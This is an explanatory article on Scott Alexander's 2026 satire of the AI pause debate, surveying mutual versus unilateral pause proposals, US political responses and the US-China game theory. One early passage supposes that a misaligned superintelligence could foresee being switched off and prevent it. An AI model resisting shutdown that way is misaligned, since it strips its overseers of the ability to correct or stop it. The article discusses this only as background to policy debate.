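# Scott Alexander's "Every Debate On Pausing AI" and the dispute over a US-China AI pause

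## What the essay says and the terms it uses

*Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a short satirical dialogue that the American writer Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 25 March 2026. One speaker, the Supporter, wants the United States to negotiate with China so that both countries pause the development of more powerful artificial intelligence together. The other, the Opponent, repeatedly objects that America must not pause alone. The Supporter has not proposed that, and spends most of the dialogue trying and failing to explain this.

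Alexander is a psychiatrist and one of the most influential essayists among people who think about AI and its dangers. He writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a rebuttal of a later Alexander essay, that he had counted Alexander among his "top-five heroes" since he was a teenager. Because Alexander has readers like Buterin, even a humorous piece of about a thousand words can start a long argument.

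The essay jokes about a dispute that is several years old. A handful of mostly American companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Some researchers, including people inside these companies, fear that future systems will escape human control and do enormous harm, which could include human extinction. A number of these researchers want to pause development. The usual objection in America is that China would continue developing AI.

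### What a pause would stop

Companies train an AI model by feeding huge quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does its tasks well. They then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, for example, uses inference and does not improve the model. Both training and inference need compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centers. In his November 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander wrote that the quality of a large general-purpose model depends mainly on how much compute went into training it.

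A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Most advocates use "pause" to mean halting or limiting the training of models more capable than that, while existing models stay in use. PauseAI, an international activist group, writes in its *FAQ* that it wants to stop only the largest general-purpose systems and that almost all existing AI would remain legal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but allow current applications to continue (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

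Advocates of a pause mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. They fear that companies will build it before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The owner of a misaligned spreadsheet assistant can simply switch it off, but a misaligned superintelligence might anticipate being switched off and prevent it.

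None of this specifies what a pause would forbid. In October 2023, Alexander's *Pause For Thought* summarized an online debate about pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. They came closest to agreeing on a government ban on frontier models, for example any trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading companies passed that threshold long ago. A reply in the comments on the 2026 essay described a range of proposals. The strictest would forbid all new training runs, while a moderate one would require a company to present a "safety case", a documented argument that the planned model will not be dangerous, before training it.

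Proposals also differ on when a pause should end, even within a single organisation. In its FAQ, PauseAI asks for a ban until people know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control. In a charter dated 26 March, the day after Alexander's essay, PauseAI Global (2026) asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place. Governments could conceivably agree on standards within a few years, but nobody knows how long provable safety would take or whether it is possible.

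### Alone, together or on condition

The essay's central distinction is between unilateral and mutual pauses. In a unilateral pause, one country or company stops regardless of what its rivals do. A mutual pause commits rivals to stop together, and people call it bilateral when the parties are the United States and China.

A conditional pause is a promise to stop if named others stop too. A chief executive can make that promise alone and immediately, without slowing anything down, because it doesn't take effect until the others sign up. One such promise achieves nothing by itself, but advocates hope that enough of them would add up to a mutual pause.

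These categories overlap slightly. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued for a version in which one company stops first and resumes training if its example does not lead others to stop. Such a pause begins unilaterally but continues only if others join. The Opponent, by contrast, uses "unilateral" to mean that America stops for good while China keeps going.

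### The march and the reading that prompted it

On Saturday 21 March 2026, four days before the essay appeared, protesters calling for a conditional pause marched through San Francisco from Anthropic's offices to those of OpenAI and xAI. The organisers, Stop The AI Race (2026), wanted each company's chief executive to promise publicly to halt work on frontier models once outside auditors could verify that all its rivals, including Chinese ones, had done the same. They wrote that slowing down "requires coordination, not unilateral action". They expected to hear the excuse that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given, that he could not slow down while "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

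The group could already point to one partial success. After it protested at Google DeepMind in September 2025, Stop The AI Race reported that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos the following January that he would be open to a conditional pause. Anthropic seemed to be moving the other way. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) that the march came after the company removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. Trazzi expected about 140 marchers and thought it would be the biggest AI safety protest yet in the United States. The event page later listed 189 attendees, while Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" for the local television station ABC7.

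One of Alexander's quotations came from the protests. He explained that he wrote the piece out of irritation at what he had been reading. Replying to a reader in the comments, he guessed that about 80% of the anti-pause articles he had come across followed the Opponent's pattern, and he said he wanted to make the pattern so obvious that the next person to meet it would recognise it as unacceptable. He put a question mark after the figure and listed no articles, so the figure is best read as an impression.

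Alexander had already made the point without satire in the November 2025 essay, where he wrote that "Most people who discuss this want a mutual pause" and quoted the same passage from PauseAI's FAQ. The satirical version annoyed some readers, who accused him of attacking a straw man, and he replied the following week in *Open Thread 427*. He wrote that there were good objections to a pause and that they were worth debating, but that the public debate had mostly failed to get past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. He meant the "Every" in the title as a joke, as in his *Every Bay Area House Party* series.

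### The Supporter's four guesses

The dialogue has twenty speeches, ten for each side. The Supporter begins by proposing talks on a bilateral agreement, which would have to be transparent and mutually enforceable. The Opponent interrupts, "We can't unilaterally pause AI! China would destroy us!" The Supporter explains that the talks are about a mutual pause and that supporters don't think a unilateral one would work either, but the Opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral pause. Eight of the Opponent's ten speeches use the word "unilateral" or "unilaterally," and in the other two the Opponent assumes the pause would be unilateral.

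After four rounds, the Supporter starts guessing what the Opponent's real worry might be. The Supporter makes four guesses and answers each one, while the Opponent keeps talking about treason and hippies. Nearly all of the essay's serious content is in these guesses and answers.

The Supporter suggests that the Opponent may be worried China would refuse, and gives three reasons it might agree. There have already been "pretty successful low-level discussions with Chinese scientists"; China is losing the race, so it has a stronger incentive to pause than America does; and Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about AI risk and alignment, which is more than the American government has done. The Supporter admits that China might still say no, and asks only that America make the offer and perhaps work out a preliminary framework to use later if a "warning shot" makes both governments more willing.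 A warning shot is an AI accident bad enough to frighten people but small enough to survive.

Alexander supports none of this in the essay. He does not say which scientists talked or what came of it, and he does not quote Xi. He had given grounds for the claim about the race in the November 2025 essay, where he estimated that America had ten times China's compute and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. But he does not argue that being behind makes China keener to pause, and his November account makes that inference look doubtful. In it, he described a Chinese strategy of accepting a modest lag in models while putting AI to work in factories, robots and drones, and wrote that the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence. A government that thinks this way may not be very eager to pause.

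The next guess is that China would sign and then cheat. The Supporter agrees that a deal would need verification, meaning the inspections, records and devices each side uses to check that the other complies. The United States and China would lightly monitor each other's data centers. The Supporter says that "actually the math mostly works out" and that this would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been.

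Alexander uses no math, names no method of monitoring, and gives no details of the nuclear comparison. The claim that a pause can be verified is probably the one that matters most, because if China could break the agreement in secret, America would be pausing alone without knowing it, which is what the Opponent keeps shouting about. Doubt about verification is therefore a decent reason to treat a mutual pause as a unilateral one, but the Opponent never gives it.

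The Opponent may instead be unwilling to lose the benefits of AI. In that case, the Supporter proposes that the two countries build the infrastructure for a pause in advance and agree on a red line, an event that would trigger it. They would also agree on green lines, the kinds of control that would have to exist before they wound the pause down. The two governments and the scientific community would all have a say. Alexander gives no example of either kind of line, so it is hard to tell whether the pause would start next year or never. The Supporter concedes that such a scheme might turn into a general hostility to technology, and says "there are steps we could take" to make that less likely, but does not name them.

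The last guess is about the economic damage from getting rid of existing chatbots. The Supporter replies that both countries would only "slow down training new AIs", and that inference could go ahead as planned. This follows from defining a pause as a limit on training alone, as PauseAI and Scher and colleagues also do. The definition doesn't settle how much a pause would cost, since companies are paying for data centers partly in the hope of training better models in them. Allowing inference may also make the inspectors' job harder. A satellite photograph might be enough to catch a cheat if every data center had to close, but if data centers stay open for inference, inspectors have to establish that the chips inside are not training the next model.

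The Supporter's answers describe several different policies. The dialogue opens with an agreement to pause, which becomes a framework to keep in reserve until a warning shot, then a pause with an agreed trigger, and finally a slowdown in training. All of them are mutual, which is enough for the joke to work, but anyone trying to estimate the downsides of a pause, or how hard it would be to police, needs to know which one is meant. Alexander was not committed to a particular design at this point. In the open thread he pointed readers to what he considered the most detailed public plan, said he had not read it closely enough to have strong opinions, and promised to return to the subject when another plan he was excited about came out.

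### The challenge and the ending

The Supporter, now exasperated, replies, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and offers three quotations as evidence. PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whom the Supporter calls the most famous proponent of a pause, writes in his book that he wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that no country suffers for agreeing. He does not want one country to stop research alone and fall behind. The third quotation is from David Krueger, the keynote speaker at the recent protests, whom Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* identifies as a computer science professor who believes AI could cause human extinction. Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then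 the United States and China, followed by an international pause. He adds that he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down. This is another claim about China that the essay does not support.

The Supporter then says that anyone who thinks somebody is demanding a unilateral pause has "a responsibility to say who it is". If the Opponent can find such a person, the Supporter promises, "I'll criticize them just as hard as you are."

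The essay's only evidence is three quotations, which Alexander uses to support the claim his satire most depends on, that "almost nobody" in the movement wants America to stop alone. If many advocates did want that, the Opponent's replies would be relevant, though still rude. But the quotations only show what three advocates have written. Those advocates are prominent, which gives the quotations some weight, but Alexander chose them, and his claim also covers everyone else in the movement.

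Within the year, by early November 2026, Alexander had published something close to the promised criticism, *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin explains this as advice to individuals. Anyone at a frontier AI company who thinks it is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and tell the media and governments why. Alexander argued against that advice, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and disliked the new essay, wrote in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that Alexander clearly still supported a global mutual pause.

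In the dialogue, the challenge has no effect. The Opponent complains that the Supporter still hasn't answered the key point, that after a unilateral pause China will win and Americans will all have to learn Chinese. The Supporter gives up and declares the debate over. This delights the Opponent, who says the Supporter has paused unilaterally and the other side can keep talking. Then the Opponent's voice fades, and the last words are "Hey, who cut my mic?" Alexander doesn't say who did, but presumably it was someone who controlled both microphones and could stop both sides, which is roughly what the Supporter wanted for AI.

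## What advocates of a pause have asked for

Alexander supported the line "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" with three quotations, and had the Supporter dare the Opponent to name someone who did. Campaigners have publicly asked for a pause since March 2023, and most of what they have asked for supports him. But on 25 March 2026, the day he published the essay, two members of Congress announced a bill that would bind the United States alone. PauseAI, the first group he quoted, had also been telling America to go first since at least 2024.

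### Six months for every lab

The first famous call for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

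The institute asked companies for a mutual pause. It is hard to say whether it wanted the same from countries, because it didn't propose a treaty or mention China in the letter. It also didn't specify which governments should impose the moratorium, or whether they should wait for each other. If the US government alone had followed the advice, the pause would have been unilateral.

The institute responded to this worry nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that only a very small pool of developers could train such models, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. That is a reasonable answer for a six-month pause, but the letter had asked for "at least" six months, and the answer becomes less convincing the longer the pause lasts.

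By the autumn of 2023, even people who had signed the letter wouldn't defend its call for a six-month pause. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. According to Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find one participant to argue for a six-month pause. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big models, so a pause of that length would change nothing.

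Alexander sorted the views he found into five groups. He called the letter's request a Simple Pause. Supporters of a Surgical Pause wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when alignment researchers would have the best models to experiment on, and then stop for as long as the leader could without being overtaken. Supporters of a Regulatory Pause wanted to stop until governments had an agency to vet new models, much as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Others wanted a Total Stop, which he thought might delay AI by a few decades, and the last group wanted no pause.

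In his summary, Alexander also wrote that the biggest disadvantage of a long pause is that it gives "bad actors (eg China)" a chance to catch up, a point the Opponent could have made. He was working out how long a Surgical Pause should last. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, he reasoned, the West should pause for 1.9999 years and use the time for safety research. This describes a unilateral pause, with China working throughout, so it is no evidence that Alexander once thought a mutual pause would help China. In the same post he made the argument he would later give to the Supporter, that America could begin negotiating a treaty and sign only if enough other countries did.

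The summary is more awkward for Scott Alexander in another respect, because it shows that in 2023 he was himself open to a cautious unilateral pause. He wrote that the leading lab could in theory carry out a Surgical Pause without coordination, and that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to do so when the time came. He was open to a strong pause with multilateral cooperation and, without it, to "a weaker one calculated not to put us behind hostile countries".

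Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, went further. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he imagined an American law that would ban training runs larger than those behind the best current models until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risks. He thought the law would probably be good even with no sign of progress on international enforcement. He was giving his opinion of a hypothetical law, not campaigning for one, but he is a fair example of someone who has supported the idea of a unilateral pause.

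### From labs to treaties

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised the 2023 letter, told The Guardian six months later that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said that many executives privately wanted a pause but that competition had trapped them, so "no company can pause alone".

If that is right, someone has to make all the companies stop at once, most obviously a government. But a government that restrains its own companies leaves foreign ones free to continue. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raised this objection to early calls for a pause, saying it was "safe to assume" that undemocratic countries would ignore a pause and use the time to gain an advantage. A treaty is meant to solve both problems by binding each government to restrain its own companies.

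*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a complete draft from November 2023, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *Urging an International AI Treaty* asked governments for worldwide limits on training compute, with a procedure for lowering them as training methods improved. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked states to promise in advance to pause once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. All of these proposals would bind many countries, as would the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025.

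Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a treaty in 2023. In a passage that Alexander's summary reproduces, he told governments that to enforce it they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one. After the letter, treaties became the main request of the organised movement. In *Theory of Change*, PauseAI argues that whoever builds powerful AI first stands to gain money or power. The group therefore doesn't expect any single company or country to stop, and concludes that the pause has to be international.

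PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would approve or refuse large training runs. The pause would have no fixed end, and PauseAI accepts that it could last forever. The group writes that if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, nobody should ever train the systems the pause covers.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make much the same demand in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, summarised it as a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. The freeze has no fixed term. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would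 keep to a treaty and help enforce it. They add that the treaty would still need real monitoring, because some governments might not be convinced.

This is the background to the three quotations in Alexander's essay, and he used them fairly. The PauseAI quotation comes from the answer to "If we Pause, what about China?" in the group's FAQ. The two quoted sentences are adjacent there, so his ellipsis omits nothing. The passage from Yudkowsky's book agrees with the argument on the book's companion website.

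The third quotation sets out David Krueger's sequence of conditional pauses. Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, had just joined a march in San Francisco whose only demand was the first step in his sequence, a promise by company leaders. Trazzi wrote beforehand that Soares would also join, along with people from PauseAI and a group called QuitGPT. Neither Krueger's sequence nor the march's demand specifies how long a pause would last, and under both, nobody has to stop until the others have agreed to stop.

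One of the marchers' grievances doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic had dropped a commitment that Stop The AI Race described as a promise to pause if its own AI became too dangerous, whatever other companies were doing. AI companies have made some of the plainest promises to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI has one similar to Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's safety policies include a pledge to pause development if a model reaches the highest level of risk, until the company can build better controls.

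### Calls that leave other countries out

PauseAI says it is "primarily" asking for an international pause, and Alexander gave too little attention to that qualifier. The group's 2024 proposal also makes a request that comes before the treaty: "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." It names the United States, "or California, specifically", because nearly all the leading companies are there.

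In the next paragraph, PauseAI concedes that it cannot expect countries or companies to give up a competitive advantage for long if others carry on, and says this is why a global pause is needed. It kept both passages when it revised the proposal in February 2025. PauseAI evidently thinks America should stop now but doubts that it will. The Opponent could still have named PauseAI when challenged to name someone who wants a unilateral pause.

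The best-known call of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, doesn't name any country. It demands a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute released it on 22 October 2025, and the first signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. More than 130,000 people have signed since.

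The statement sets clear conditions for ending the ban, but it doesn't specify who should impose it or whether one country should do so before the others. A signatory could want a world treaty or an act of Congress. Presumably the institute kept the text short so that people as different as a prince and a populist could sign it, but the text leaves out the point that Alexander's two speakers argue about.

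Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made a much more specific proposal, a bill that would immediately halt the building of AI data centers in the United States. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The halt would last until the country had national safeguards to ensure that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains, and that data centers did not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. None of these conditions depends on China or any other country stopping.

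Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would also ban exports of American AI computing equipment to any country without comparable safeguards, which they said would stop "a global race". The ban would slow rivals without an agreement, and would slow China only as far as China relies on American hardware. To promote the bill, Sanders's office also cited Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as sympathetic to slowing down. Its press release accurately reported that both had said they would do so if other countries did too, but the bill has no such condition.

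The bill would slow the growth of AI in one country, partly because of concerns about household electricity bills. Companies could keep training new models in their existing data centers, at least until they ran short of compute. The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced on 24 June, would also stop companies from expanding those data centers until Congress passed comprehensive legislation on AI. The bill is not quite a pause in the sense most advocates use, but Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez called it one, justified it partly by the danger to humanity, and meant America to act without waiting for other countries. It also had many supporters. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoriums on data centers already in force and proposals in 12 states.

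### After the essay

Stop The AI Race marched again on 11 July 2026, past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. The marchers repeated the conditional demand from March, which Trazzi now summarised as a promise to stop if every other major AI company "(and China)" did the same. Robin Sloan, who joined the march, wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general, but was impressed by the "elegance" of the demand.

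In a remark that Trazzi quoted, Alexander told his readers that participants in the march were about half "from our conspiracy" and half "from random anti-data-center-type groups". He thought such a march had to work that way. This mix complicates his "almost nobody" claim, since the second group presumably had some sympathy for a halt to building in America alone, although nobody seems to have asked them.

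Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In the text, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They wanted the ability to slow down together later and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, did not ask anyone to stop. Their request is close to the framework the Supporter suggests keeping in reserve for a warning shot.

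Critics attacked the employees' request from opposite sides, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained that the companies "could just stop". Catalini was objecting to a unilateral slowdown, which the employees hadn't requested, and Sinofsky was criticizing that omission. Catalini's question would fit unchanged in Alexander's dialogue, though it is a better question if Catalini meant to ask why China would join a pause.

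By the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the leaders of the American AI industry were converging on Tegmark's conclusion from 2023, that they might soon need to slow down and that none of them could do so alone. In a September letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, and to keep working together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. Their request is close to that of the 2023 letter, but it replaces the six-month period with a condition for stopping.

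### How well the claim holds up

The demands of the organised campaigns for a pause support Alexander's account. PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Soares, Krueger, the San Francisco marchers and the people drafting treaties all make a mutual pause central to their demands. None of their main demands would have America stay paused while China continued, which is the policy the Opponent keeps attacking.

Alexander's claim that "almost nobody" asks for a unilateral pause is still too strong. PauseAI asks the United States to move first, even if it expects nothing to come of it. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want the United States to act alone, and they have more power to bring that about than anyone Alexander quoted. He could hardly have been expected to know about a bill announced the same day, but the local moratoriums already existed. It would have been safer to say that hardly anyone who campaigns mainly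 about superintelligence makes a unilateral pause their chief demand.

One objection to the essay is that the phrase "international agreement" doesn't appear in the best-known calls for a pause, so people can't be blamed for not knowing that advocates want one. The phrase is absent from the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, which have reached far more people than any treaty proposal. Someone who knew only those two texts, and knew that most of the leading labs were American, might well assume that advocates wanted America to stop alone. That excuses the Opponent's first interruption but not the second, because the Supporter has said "bilateral" twice by then.

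## The argument that a pause would hand the lead to China

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has put the Opponent's case better than the Opponent does. At a public event on 8 September 2026 he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes the remark and points out that it assumes China would not cooperate. Unlike the Opponent's arguments, Bessent's objection addresses the proposal for a mutual pause, because if he is right about China, the US could only pause unilaterally.

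### What officials and investors were answering

Most other well-known statements of the China objection were replies to people who hadn't proposed an agreement with China. In June 2023, less than three months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, and argued that the greatest risk was China winning global dominance in AI. He proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose". Andreessen was answering fears about AI in general, and he didn't discuss whether the US and China might pause together.

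JD Vance, the vice president, was more hesitant. Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, asked him whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His concern about China was reasonable, since the question was about a pause by the American government.

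The largest batch of statements came in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter at President Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

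The reporter hadn't mentioned a deal with China, so Trump can't be blamed for not discussing one, but the idea was available. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026) that one of Amodei's three proposals was a worldwide consensus on regulation. The day Trump spoke, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, said on American television that he hoped for "mutual slowing" with China.

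By 14 September, Trump was calling attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and saying he was the only guardrail it needed, as The Irish Times reported in *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later he had dinner with Amodei and still opposed a slowdown. According to Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, he argued that strict regulation could let China overtake America. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told interviewers that AI needed "some guardrails", but that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat.

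David Sacks, by contrast, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were setting the pace. Sacks is a technology investor who was the White House's adviser on AI until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks objected to what the companies wanted in return, accusing them of seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and a government approval process that would override product liability.

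This advice is hard to reconcile with the China objection. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped voluntarily, China could catch up just as easily as if Congress had ordered them to stop. Sacks may have been challenging the companies to stop because he doubted they would.

When Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported the following month. The phrase means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Vance was also suspicious in September, when he said it was odd that the leading companies were asking for regulation and compared their request to a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reported that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that dealt with the risks and kept America ahead of China.

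The suspicion is reasonable. Established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and even a halt to training could help them by letting them keep selling their existing models without paying to develop new ones. But the suspicion is about who writes the rules in America. It would apply even if China didn't exist, and it has no bearing on whether a treaty with China would work.

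Bessent makes the most developed version of the China objection, because he also explains what he thinks the lead is for. In May 2026 he said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An account published by Senator Banks's office (2026) quotes him as saying that China was willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead".

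If Bessent is right, stopping first would give up the lead that brought China into talks. I think most negotiators would agree that a country that has already stopped has less to offer in exchange for the other side stopping. But a lead is only useful in bargaining if the country holding it might give some of it up. If America has to stay ahead before, during and after the talks, it isn't obvious what China would gain by agreeing to slow down.

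Bessent has put the US lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, whereas Alexander estimated one to two years in November 2025. If Bessent is right, a unilateral six-month pause could use up the whole lead.

The Center for American Progress offered an optimistic reading of his September remark, in which Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind, and a pessimistic one, in which it wouldn't. Later events slightly favour the pessimistic reading. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In October, Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI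 but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In late November, Vance was still talking about an "arms race with China", according to Gooding's *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales*. The agreement was a weak test of the two readings because an alert system is far more limited than a pause.

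### Reasons to distrust even a mutual offer

A careful opponent could listen to the Supporter, accept that the proposal really is mutual, and still turn it down.

One reason is that American activists can march past Anthropic's offices and lobby Congress, but they can't do the same in Beijing. If a campaign for a mutual pause succeeds in only one country, that country will probably be America. The result might look like the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would stop construction in America without requiring anything of China. A conditional promise avoids this problem because it has no effect until the Chinese companies stop too. But public pressure could still weaken America's negotiating position if American voters were impatient for a deal and the Chinese government was willing to wait.

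America's openness would also bind it more tightly than China, even if both countries signed identical terms. If an American company secretly broke a treaty, an employee might resign and tell the newspapers, and Congress might hold hearings. A Chinese engineer who spoke out would be taking a much greater risk. The imbalance is smaller for secret government projects, because American military and intelligence agencies can keep secrets too. This imbalance is a good reason to insist on inspections, but whether they could make up for it depends largely on how well outsiders can tell what a data center's chips are doing.

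An opponent may also suspect that if the talks failed, the Supporter would want America to pause anyway. Someone who believes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, might think that America should refuse to build superintelligence whatever China does, and might ask for a mutual pause first because it sounds more reasonable. Yudkowsky has explicitly rejected stopping alone, and it would be unfair to assume he is lying. But Karnofsky was willing to consider an American law without international enforcement, and PauseAI tells the United States to go first, so the suspicion has some basis. The best reply is that failed talks would bind nobody, so the president could carry on as before.

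The last reason would hold even if inspections were perfect. America's lead depends heavily on having more and better chips than China, and a pause on training would not stop China from building chip factories and improving its technology. If the agreement collapsed after five years, China might be much closer to America when the race resumed.

China would improve its chipmaking with or without a pause, but without one America could use its advantage in the meantime to build better models. Negotiators could respond by limiting chip production as well as training, which would make the treaty broader and harder to police, or by keeping American export controls in place, which would make it less attractive to China. A short pause would give China less time to catch up, so an opponent who relies on this argument should care a great deal about how long the pause would last.

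### A worked example

Simple game theory shows how the Opponent and the Supporter can both be right. Suppose America and China each choose whether to pause or race, and score the results as follows, using illustrative numbers.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | America 6, China 6 | America 0, China 10 |
| **America races** | America 10, China 0 | America 2, China 2 |

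Call the four scores T, P, R and S. T is the temptation to race alone, worth 10. P is what each side gets if both pause, worth 6. R is what each gets if both race, worth 2, and S is what a country gets for pausing alone, worth 0. (Textbooks usually swap the meanings of P and R.)

The Opponent assumes that China will race. America then gets a payoff of 0 if it pauses and 2 if it races, so the Opponent concludes that it should race. The Supporter argues that the two countries should make a deal, because each gets 6 if they both pause and only 2 if they both race.

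The Supporter still has a problem, because neither side would keep a bare promise to pause. America does better by racing whether China pauses (10 rather than 6) or races (2 rather than 0), and China faces the same choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

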